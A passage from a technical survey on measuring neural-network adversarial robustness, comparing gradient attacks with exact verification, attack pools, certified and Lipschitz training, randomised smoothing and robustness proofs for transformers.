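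Unit 2 is on wherever x₂ − x₁ exceeds 0.5. That region is a triangle of area 1.125 in a square of area 4, so a random start lands in it about 28% of the time. Everywhere in the triangle, gradient steps lower x₁ and raise x₂, so unit 2 stays on and the attack reaches the true maximum. The probability that ten independent random starts all miss the triangle is 0.72¹⁰, or about 4%. It takes 21 starts to bring that probability below 0.1%. Calculating how many starts are enough requires knowing the size of the triangle.

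### Distances to the nearest adversarial example

*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) compared the distortion found by an attack with the exact minimum, on a digit classifier with about 20,000 weights and 24 units in each hidden layer. The experiment used ten MNIST images, with all nine wrong digits as targets for each, which gave 90 cases. The Carlini–Wagner attack, an iterative gradient method that looks for the smallest perturbation producing a chosen class, supplied a starting distance. Reluplex then narrowed down the true minimum distance by bisection, to within 0.001.

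They repeated this for a second network, trained on adversarial examples. The table covers only the cases in which Reluplex finished.

| Training | Norm | Cases finished | Mean distance, attack | Mean distance, exact | Mean reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial | ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
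| Adversarial | ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The 34.9% average comes from only six cases, too few to be reliable. The other averages are low, but they include many cases where the true minimum distance was 30% or 40% below the distance the attack found. The errors also clustered by image. For one 9 given to the adversarially trained network, the true distance was 21% to 47% below the attack's, depending on the target digit.

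Carlini and colleagues traced the worst cases to the same cause as in the example network. The gradient at the original image led away from the nearest adversarial example, towards a worse local optimum. A small step in the right direction was enough to redirect the attack, but random steps hardly helped. This is expected with 784 pixels, since a random direction is almost at right angles to the one needed.

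The averages for the ordinary network may not hold for the cases Reluplex did not finish. The attack's mean ℓ∞ distance was 0.063 over all 90 cases but 0.042 over the finished ones, so Reluplex mostly finished on images close to the decision boundary.

Even so, the attack alone would have given nearly the right estimate of how much adversarial training helped. In the 35 ℓ∞ cases that finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the exact mean distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The mean distance found by the attack rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. The two factors are close because the attack overestimated the mean distance by a similar proportion on both networks. Adversarial training did, however, reduce the exact distance in seven of the 35 cases, by 12.8% on average.

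### Success at a fixed radius

Tjeng and colleagues instead counted how many test images PGD could successfully attack within a fixed ℓ∞ radius. They trained the digit classifier with an exact adversarial error of 4.38% and three more with the same architecture, each to be robust at a larger radius. They tested every network at its own training radius. The last column of the table leaves out images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation.

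| Radius ε | Ordinary error | Adversarial error, PGD | Adversarial error, exact | Vulnerable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

At ε = 0.1, 249 of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified but vulnerable, and PGD failed to find an adversarial example for 27 of them, or about one in nine. This lowered the measured adversarial error by only 0.27 percentage points. At ε = 0.4, PGD missed 976 vulnerable images and so underestimated the adversarial error by almost ten percentage points.

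The larger radius is only part of the reason. When Tjeng and colleagues compared images with the same minimum distortion across the four networks, PGD still succeeded less often on the networks trained for larger radii. Training for a larger radius had therefore also made the networks harder for PGD to search.

### Why misses cluster near the radius

In all four networks, PGD almost always succeeded on images whose minimum distortion was small, but its success rate dropped sharply as the minimum distortion approached ε. Tjeng and colleagues explain this with basins of attraction, where the basin of an adversarial example is the set of starting points from which the attack's steps lead to it. When the nearest adversarial example is close to the original image, a large part of the ε-ball around the image is usually adversarial, and the basins together cover most of the ball. When the nearest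 one is almost at the ball's surface, the ball may contain only a small adversarial region with a small basin.

Varying the threshold in the example network at ε = 1 shows the effect. For thresholds up to 1.5, the minimum distortion is at most 0.64, and 91% of random starts succeed because both the right edge and the corner (−1, 1) count as successes. For thresholds between 1.5 and 3.3, the minimum distortion is between 0.64 and 1, and 28% of starts succeed because only the corner counts.

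An attack that overestimates the minimum distortion gives a wrong verdict only when ε lies between the true distortion and the attack's estimate. With a threshold of 1.2, the minimum distortion is 0.58, but an attack from the origin first succeeds at a radius of 0.7. This overestimates the distance by about 21%, and the verdict is wrong only for ε between 0.58 and 0.7. If an attack overestimated every distance by 5%, then at ε = 0.1 it would miss only the inputs whose true distortion is between about 0.095 and 0.1.

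The number of inputs in such a band depends on the network. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Hoos and van Rijn use verifiers to study how the critical ε, the radius at which an input stops being robust, varies across a dataset. They found that adversarial training usually improves this distribution considerably and changes its shape, so that it mostly no longer follows a log-normal curve. Two networks can therefore have different numbers of inputs whose critical ε is just below a given radius, and the same attack would miss more of them on one network than on the other. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a designer could exploit this by training a network so that as many inputs as possible have a critical ε just under the tested radius. The network would then look robust to PGD while still being vulnerable.

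### Weak gradients and too few steps

Better attack settings would probably have closed part of the gap at ε = 0.4. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) ran PGD with five random starts on a similar digit classifier, also trained to be provably robust at that radius. The adversarial error under PGD was 45.0%, which is 2.6 percentage points below the exact value of 47.6%. The gap for the network of Tjeng and colleagues was 9.8 points. The two networks were trained separately, so the attack may not account for the whole difference.

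Lee and Chandrakasan identify three reasons why gradient attacks fail on inputs that are not robust:

- **The loss is almost zero.** Attacks usually follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which measures how little probability the network gives to the correct class. If the correct class leads by a wide margin, the loss and its gradient round to zero, much as they do when a sigmoid unit is saturated. Aiming for the second most likely class restores a usable gradient.
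- **Units switch along the way.** On one CIFAR-10 network, an FGSM step of 8/255 switched 7.7% of the ReLU units and changed the selected value in 20.6% of the max-pooling units, so the gradient at the start no longer described the network at the end.
- **The attack stops too early.** One network, trained with an unusually strong penalty on large weights, was 7.1% accurate against PGD with five steps. With 100 steps, its accuracy fell below 0.1%.

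Correcting for near-zero loss and switching raised the digit classifier's measured adversarial error to 45.9%, still leaving a gap of 1.7 points. Lee and Chandrakasan conclude that the gap may have other causes, or that there may be better corrections for these two.

To handle switching units, an attack can replace ReLU with the smooth function softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ), when computing the gradient, but still test the resulting perturbation on the real network. In the example, this changes the gradient at the origin from (1, −1) to about (−0.51, 0.58), because unit 2 now contributes even though it is off. One sign step at ε = 1 then reaches the true maximum at (−1, 1). At ε = 0.5, however, the softplus gradient leads to an output of 0.8, while the ordinary gradient finds the true maximum of 1.0. An attacker who tries both gradients and keeps the better result gets the exact maximum at every radius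 in this example.

Weak attacks can also make wider networks look more robust than they are. Lee and Chandrakasan trained CIFAR-10 networks of the same design with different numbers of units per layer. Under ordinary PGD with an ℓ2 radius of 1, a network 16 times as wide as the narrowest was 10.1 percentage points more accurate. After the corrections for near-zero loss and switching, the difference was 0.4 points. Most of the wide networks' apparent advantage came from larger score margins, which pushed the loss towards zero and left PGD without a gradient to follow.

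### Pools of attacks

In 2023, Marro and Lombardi measured how well seven attacks do together. For each input, they ran PGD, the similar Basic Iterative Method, FGSM, the Carlini–Wagner attack, DeepFool, the Brendel–Bethge attack and random noise, and kept the smallest successful perturbation. They then computed the exact ℓ∞ distance with the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues.

The test used about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and nine networks per dataset with roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. Of each nine, three were trained normally, three on PGD perturbations, and three on PGD perturbations with pruning and a penalty that reduces the number of unstable ReLUs. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the exact distance explained by a linear fit to the pool's distance.

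| Dataset | Attack settings | Mean overestimate | Within 1/255 of the exact distance | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | strong | 4.09% | 80% | 0.992 |
| MNIST | faster | 4.65% | 78% | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | strong | 2.21% | 98% | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | faster | 2.04% | 99% | 0.998 |

The difference of 1/255 is the smallest step in pixel value in an ordinary 8-bit image. The faster attacks took about eight hours on a desktop computer, while the main experiment, including the exact computations, used about 45,000 core-hours on a cluster.

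Because the error is regular, Marro and Lombardi suggest correcting for it. If a pool always overestimated distances by 10%, dividing its results by 1.1 would give the exact values. A corrected distance is still an estimate, since a high R² describes the whole set of images and does not limit the error on any one. The averages also leave out inputs for which the solver could not prove an optimum. If those inputs are harder to attack, the true overestimates are larger.

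The choice of attacks mattered more than their number. A pool of three attacks (the Basic Iterative Method, Brendel–Bethge and Carlini–Wagner) had an R² between 0.935 and 0.993, depending on the dataset and settings. Removing FGSM and random noise from the full pool made almost no difference.

All the adversarial examples, exact and heuristic, are available in the UG100 dataset. Developers of a new attack can run it on the same images and networks to measure how far its results are from the optimum, without repeating the exact computation.

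### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the use of different baselines. Carlini and colleagues give reductions relative to the attack's distance, while Marro and Lombardi give overestimates relative to the exact distance. If the exact distance is 30% to 40% below the attack's, the attack overestimated it by 43% to 67%. The average reduction of 11.6% corresponds to an overestimate of about 13%, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 2% to 5% for the pool.

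Pooling attacks probably explains much of the remaining difference. Carlini and colleagues tested one attack, and when it did badly on an image for one target digit, it tended to do badly for others too. Different methods are less likely to fail on the same image. Marro and Lombardi also accepted any wrong class, while Carlini and colleagues required a particular one. With nine acceptable classes, an attack that does badly on one of them may still find the nearest adversarial example through another.

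PGD missed 43% of vulnerable images at ε = 0.4, which is a failure rate at one radius and doesn't measure how much PGD overestimates the minimum distortion. A small overestimate can cause many misses if many images have minimum distortions just under ε, while a large overestimate causes none if ε is well above the distance the attack finds. Converting between the miss rate and the overestimate requires knowing how the minimum distortions are distributed.

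The training method also affects the comparison. The networks that Tjeng and colleagues tested at the larger radii were trained to minimise a certified bound, unlike those in the other two distance studies. In experiments by Lee and Chandrakasan on CIFAR-10, correcting the PGD attack reduced the measured accuracy of an adversarially trained network only from 65.6% to 64.8%. For a network trained with spectral normalisation, which limits the size of each weight matrix, the correction reduced measured accuracy from 7.5% to 2.3%, so the uncorrected attack had overstated robust accuracy by more than a factor of three.

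### Attack pools in 2026

Attacks have improved since these studies. The standard tool for ranking robust image classifiers is AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks run at a single radius. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) instead built pools of attacks that search for the smallest perturbation. An algorithm divides a fixed number of queries (forward and backward passes through the network) among the attacks that contribute most. They tested the pools on 13 defended CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers not used to build them. For the ℓ2 norm, a pool with 4,000 queries matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries. For the ℓ1 norm, a pool matched or beat AutoAttack on 8 classifiers with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000.

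Scionis and colleagues score an attack by comparing the distances it finds with the smallest that any attack in their collection found. A perfect score means only that no other attack in the collection found a smaller distance. In the example network with a threshold of 2, FGSM and PGD both give a distance of 1.5 if they start at the origin and follow the ordinary gradient. In a collection of just those two, both would score perfectly, although the smallest possible distance is 0.74.

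## What exact results on small networks say about realistic models

An exact optimum holds only for one set of weights, one input, one norm and one radius. In the example network, the largest rise in output from the origin is 3.0 over the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 and 1.61 over the ℓ2 ball of the same radius. If one more training step lowered unit 2's output weight from 3 to 2.9, the largest rise over the ℓ∞ ball would fall to 2.85. Raising the output to 2 takes an ℓ∞ perturbation of size 0.74 from the origin, but only 0.24 from (−0.5, 0.5).

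A robustness certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a model can also get a certificate for an input it is confidently wrong about, and its prediction is then wrong throughout the certified ball around that input. They also distinguish being robust from being certifiable. A linear classifier is trivial to certify but may have tiny margins, while a heavily trained deep model may be hard to fool even though there is no way to prove it.

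### From tested inputs to new ones

Suppose an exact method proves a network robust at 100 inputs drawn independently from some population. If the network fails on a share p of that population, the probability of no failures among the 100 inputs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This is 5% when p is 0.0295, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3%. For n inputs without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 inputs. A single failure among 100 inputs raises the limit to 4.7%.

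Timeouts weaken the result considerably. If the solver proves 96 of the 100 inputs robust and runs out of time on the other four, all four may be failures, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 9%. Excluding them would give a limit of 3.1%, but it would apply only to inputs the solver can finish.

The adversarial error of 4.38% that Tjeng and colleagues computed is exact for the 10,000 test images. As an estimate for new images from the same source, it has a sampling error of about 0.4 percentage points in either direction.

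These limits don't apply to inputs from another distribution, such as photographs from a different camera, or if someone used the test inputs to choose the network. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compares tuning on the CIFAR-10 test set with tuning on separate validation images, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Tuning on the test set almost always gave a better trade-off between ordinary and certified accuracy, and the paper concludes that earlier published results are substantially inflated. Each certificate can be valid even when the reported average is too high.

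A claim about an architecture or a training method applies to many possible networks, so testing it requires a sample of networks. If five networks trained from different random starting weights all pass a test, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of such networks that would fail is still 45%, however many inputs each network was tested on.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, try to avoid sampling inputs. Their verifier, VHAGaR, searches for the smallest δ such that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction for any possible input whose predicted class leads by at least δ. Inputs with a smaller lead are close to a decision boundary, where some changes of class are unavoidable.

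Suppose the example network assigns outputs below 2 to one class and the rest to another. Its steepest slope is 6 for the ℓ∞ norm, so a perturbation of 0.1 can raise the output by at most 0.6, and every input with an output below 1.4 is safe. This cutoff can't be raised, because for some inputs a perturbation of 0.1 can raise the output from exactly 1.4 to 2. These inputs lie in the piece where only unit 2 is on. The network might never receive one in practice, in which case the cutoff could be stricter than necessary. VHAGaR has the same limitation, since it includes meaningless noise among the possible images.

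In one test on a convolutional digit classifier, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen covered the centre of each image with a black 3 by 3 square. They asked how far the score for 2 must exceed the scores for other digits to guarantee that the square cannot change the classification from 2 to 3. Their verifier, VHAGaR, found the exact margin within three hours. Methods that sampled inputs gave lower bounds about a third as large, so they missed images with larger margins that the square could still cause to be classified as 3.

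### Uses that need no extrapolation

One counterexample disproves a general claim, and the size of the network is then irrelevant. For instance, one might hope that every continuous piecewise linear function has some ReLU network on which the triangle relaxation is exact. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Multi-Neuron Unleashes Expressivity of ReLU Networks Under Convex Relaxation*, cite a proof that the maximum of two inputs has no such network. For inputs between 0 and 1, the obvious construction is

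max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

At (1, 1) the triangle relaxation lets the ReLU output 0.5 instead of 0, so the relaxed maximum is 1.5, while the true maximum is 1. Other networks that compute the same function may have a smaller error, but the theorem rules out an error of zero.

Similarly, the seven cases in which Carlini and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced the exact distance disprove the claim that it always helps.

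Developers can also check an attack against exact optima to find faults before using it on larger models. Passing this check shows only that the attack works on networks like those tested.

Researchers can use the exact worst case to check whether a proposed mechanism for adversarial vulnerability accounts for the whole effect. If interference between features makes a small network vulnerable, the formula for interference should predict the exact worst-case change, and removing the interference should reduce that change by the predicted amount. If researchers used an attack instead of the exact value, a mismatch could come from the attack rather than the proposed mechanism. A match with the exact value would show that the mechanism is sufficient in that network. Researchers would still have to look for it in large models, as Stevinson and colleagues did when they compared attacks on vision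 transformers with the interference pattern.

Many theorems about random networks apply only at widths far beyond those of any real network. Exact computation can test whether their predictions already hold at a width of 50 or 500. It can also reveal errors in software, such as the invalid Lipschitz bounds that Splittgerber found.

### Why small networks may mislead

A reasonable starting hypothesis is that large networks share the weaknesses of small ones, because both use the same kinds of units and training algorithms. However, several things change with scale.

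The effect of a given perturbation radius depends on the number of inputs. An ℓ2 perturbation of 0.5, spread evenly, changes each of a digit's 784 pixels by 4.6/255, but each of VGG-16's 150,528 inputs by only 0.33/255. With a fixed ℓ∞ radius, more inputs can make the worst-case change in the output larger. If two gradients have the same ℓ2 norm, each spread evenly over its inputs, the one with 150,528 inputs has an ℓ1 norm 14 times as large as the one with 784, so the linear formula gives a worst-case change 14 times as large.

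Additional layers also bend the linear pieces further and usually loosen certified bounds, so both attacks and certificates may do worse on deeper networks.

The networks on which solvers can finish are often ones trained to be easy to verify, which makes them a biased sample. Mao and colleagues summarise earlier work showing that training with interval bounds strongly constrains the signs of the weights and severely limits what the network can do. Ordinary training does not impose these constraints on a large model. PGD missed 43% of the vulnerable images on one network trained for verification, but it could miss a larger or smaller share on an ordinary large model.

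A small gap between attack and optimum in small networks does not limit the gap in large ones. Consider a single ReLU unit with d inputs,

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + … + x_d − d + 1),

over the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around the origin. The maximum is 1, at the corner where every input is 1. The unit is on only near that corner, and everywhere else the gradient is zero. PGD from a random point succeeds only if it starts where the unit is on, a region that takes up 1/(2ᵈ·d!) of the ball. With two inputs that is one eighth, so 20 random starts find the maximum with a probability of 93%. With ten inputs it is about one in 3.7 billion.

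A better attack, such as one that uses the gradient of a smooth approximation to ReLU, would solve this problem, and trained networks may not behave this way. But the example shows that an attack that works well on two inputs doesn't necessarily work well on ten.

### Certified training, Lipschitz limits and randomised smoothing

For large models, researchers usually give up exact answers and change the model so that a guarantee is easier to obtain. Certified training does this by minimising an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on that loss, namely the loss at the perturbations an attack finds.

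The upper bound often comes from interval arithmetic, and the method is then called interval bound propagation (IBP). For the example network at ε = 0.5, IBP would penalise an output of 2.5, although the true maximum is 1.0, and would shrink weights whose effects cancel. The resulting network is easier to certify but often less accurate. Newer variants mix interval bounds with attacks to lose less accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* found that three of these variants performed about equally well, with MTL-IBP slightly ahead.

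Another approach limits the Lipschitz constant by design. If no layer can increase the ℓ2 distance between two inputs, neither can the whole network, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The Lipschitz certificate for a lead of m then has an ℓ2 radius of m/√2. One ordinary run of the network gives m, so the certificate takes almost no extra computation.

A large lead does little to protect a network without a limit on how fast that lead can shrink as the input changes. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a lead of 10.2 but lost it within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

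The main difficulty is limiting the slope without making the network too weak to fit the data. Many designs use orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) keep these matrices orthogonal throughout training, up to small numerical errors that they correct regularly. They also replace convolutions with shifts of the image features and use absolute values instead of ReLU. This let them train models with up to two billion parameters.

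Randomised smoothing works with any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common class. If the top class has probability p_A under the noise and the runner-up has p_B, the prediction is constant within an ℓ2 radius of

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. Brau and colleagues explain that this is another Lipschitz certificate, because adding noise limits how fast Φ⁻¹(p_A) can change, whatever the original classifier does.

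Since the probabilities are estimated from samples, the certificate can be wrong. Hu and colleagues report that its error rate is usually kept below 0.1% and that each image takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network. Large radii require especially many samples. If all 10,000 noisy copies of an image get the same class, p_A is at least 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.6 for σ = 0.5. If all 100,000 copies get the same class, the radius is still only 1.9. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network.

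### Certified and attacked accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Robust accuracy is 100% minus the adversarial error, so certificates give its lower limit and attacks its upper limit. Without attack results, ordinary accuracy serves as the upper limit, because a misclassified image cannot count as robust. The table shows these limits for some of the strongest recent networks and for two that Kaulen trained to be verifiable. The usual ℓ∞ radius is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

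| Dataset | Norm and radius | Network | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.14 | LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | 81.7% | 92.7% (ordinary accuracy) |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.42 | LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | 55.8% | 92.7% (ordinary accuracy) |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | Kaulen's wider network | 60.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Kaulen's narrower network | 35.5% | 36.8% |
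| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | best adversarially trained network | none | 74% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.14 | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 41.2% | 57.0% (ordinary accuracy) |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 22.4% | 41.0% (ordinary accuracy) |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | MeanSparse Swin-L | none | 62.1% |

The 74% figure comes from Brau and colleagues, and the last row comes from *VanillaBench* (2026), which measures how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose. Its CIFAR-10 models reach between 27% and 64% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. LipNeXt can be compared with BRONet, the best design from 2025, which had a certified accuracy of 78.3% on CIFAR-10 and 40.7% on ImageNet, both at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14.

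At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the network with the best accuracy under attack scores about twice as high as Kaulen's, but a stronger attack could in principle reduce that accuracy to zero. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey and testing tool, reports that when AutoAttack's developers re-tested more than 50 defended models, they often found the published accuracy to be more than ten percentage points too high. Current models have already been tested with AutoAttack, so a drop of that size is less likely for them, though nobody has proved it impossible.

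The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ rows are not directly comparable, but an ℓ2 certificate can be converted into an ℓ∞ one, because an ℓ∞ perturbation of size r in d dimensions has an ℓ2 length of at most r√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.42 also covers every ℓ∞ perturbation up to 1.9/255. LipNeXt's certified accuracy at that ℓ∞ radius is therefore at least 55.8%, close to the 60.3% that a complete verifier proved for Kaulen's wider network at 2/255. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values, so an ℓ2 certificate of radius 1 covers ℓ∞ perturbations only up to 0.66/255, about a sixth of the radius used in the attacks.

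More data and computation may raise both limits, but slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. The network with 74% accuracy under attack used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Its developers' scaling law predicts that reaching a plateau of about 90% would take around 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

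### Trends across a series of sizes

A series of networks of increasing size gives better grounds for extrapolation than one small network, especially when an attack and a certificate bound robust accuracy at each size. Suppose robust accuracy is between 50% and 52% for a small network, between 55% and 58% for a medium one, and between 40% and 63% for a large one. It rises from small to medium but may rise or fall from medium to large, so the trend is proven only up to the medium size.

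Hu and colleagues trained such a series on 400 of the ImageNet classes, with 32 layers and an ℓ2 radius of 1. The last column is certified accuracy divided by ordinary accuracy.

| Width | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified share of correct images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40.5% | 22.9% | 57% |
| 1,456 | 43.5% | 24.5% | 56% |
| 2,048 | 45.8% | 26.2% | 57% |
| 2,896 | 48.5% | 28.2% | 58% |
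| 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% | 58% |

Certified accuracy rose steadily with width, almost entirely because the wider networks classified more images correctly. The share of correctly classified images that had a certificate hardly changed. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, however, stability under attack fell as width increased. Those networks had no built-in limit on their slope, so the effect of width seems to depend on the training method.

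Depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, certified accuracy rose from 24.7% with 16 layers to 26.9% with 64, and was 26.8% with 128.

The trend also depended on the data. On CIFAR-10, doubling the width from 1,024 to 2,048 raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14 from 71.2% to 73.2%, but lowered it at 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting on a small dataset, and larger models improved again once the training data included generated images. Extrapolating from the CIFAR-10 results at the larger radius would have given the wrong direction for ImageNet.

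### Changes that norms do not describe

Real inputs also change in ways that a norm ball describes badly. If a white stroke on a black background moves by one pixel, some pixels change from 0 to 1, so the ℓ∞ size of the change is 1. A ball that large contains every possible image. A certificate at radius 0.1 therefore does not cover the shift, although a person would barely notice it.

For other changes, the worst case over the norm ball greatly overstates the effect. Changing an image's brightness adds the same amount t to every pixel, which in the example network moves the input from (0, 0) to (t, t). Unit 2 depends on the difference x₂ − x₁, which stays at 0, so it never switches on. For t between −1 and 1, the output never exceeds its starting value of 0.3, whereas an arbitrary ℓ∞ perturbation of the same size can raise it by 3.0.

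Changes in brightness are also easy to analyse exactly. They have only one parameter, so the possible inputs lie on a line, and a network with one hidden layer has few linear pieces along it. VHAGaR handles brightness, translation, occlusion and three other such changes, as well as ℓ∞ perturbations. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested it on small classifiers for digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 images. Separate proofs for each kind of change do not cover combinations, such as an image that is both darker and shifted.

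### Language models

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model represents each token as a vector, but most points in a norm ball around that vector correspond to no token. A certificate for the ball would cover many inputs that no text can produce, and might miss a synonym whose vector is outside the ball.

With a finite vocabulary, one can find the worst case for very small changes by trying them all. For a text of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, there are about 600,000 ways to replace one token and about 170 billion ways to replace two. Brau and colleagues describe an alternative that measures changes by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions. The method bounds how much one edit can change each layer's output, and so certifies robustness to a number of edits in a single run.

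Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are hard to analyze this way because of their attention layers. An attention layer averages the token vectors using weights that depend on products of those same vectors. Because the inputs also determine the weights, the layer's slope has no upper limit over the whole input space, just as the slope of x² has none. The slope is finite on any bounded region, but the bounds are usually loose. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

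*Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) gives an algorithm that can prove a model is "overwhelmed" by a fixed text. This means that the model's next token stays the same whatever other text, up to a given length, comes between the fixed text and a fixed last token. The algorithm bounds W, the largest difference in any token's score between two allowed inputs. It then runs the model on one allowed input and measures the top token's lead over the runner-up. If W is less than half the lead, the top token cannot change. For example, if the lead is 3 and W is 1.4, the top token's score can fall by at most 1.4 and a rival's can rise by at most 1.4, which leaves a lead of at least 0.2.

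The algorithm bounds W by bounding how much attention the free tokens can attract. Suppose each fixed token has an attention score of at least 0 and each free token a score of at most 1. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, and for 20 free tokens these exponentials add up to at most 20e ≈ 54. The free tokens therefore get at most about 35% of the attention when there are 100 fixed tokens and 10% when there are 500, and a long enough fixed text can make their share negligible.

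The experiments were narrower than the theorem. Stambler and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on news articles and limited the free text to reorderings of a single passage, from *Hamlet* or *The Old Man and the Sea*. Twenty different tokens can appear in 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so a proof covers far more cases than anyone could test. The algorithm proved that some fixed texts of up to 500 tokens overwhelmed the model. The bound on W hardly changed until the input reached about 180 tokens, where it dropped sharply, and it dropped sharply again at about 350.

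Considering only reorderings makes the proof easier. Stambler and colleagues define normalisation using averages over all the tokens, which reordering leaves unchanged, so they only have to bound the attention layer. Their model also differs from most deployed models in this respect, because ordinary layer normalisation works on each token separately. They say that the method extends to several layers in principle, but that the bounds become too loose to be useful.

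They also checked whether the effect lasts as the model writes more text. With the *Hamlet* passage and a repeated or random fixed text, the proof still held as the model added tokens. With news sentences as the fixed text, or with the longer passage from Hemingway, it failed after a few tokens. These failures may be due to looser bounds, since a failed proof does not show that the output can change.

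A proof that the output cannot change identifies a fault here, though it is usually good news for an image classifier, because an overwhelmed model ignores part of its input. For example, if the model gives the same answer for both orders of two lines of code, it cannot report which line comes first.
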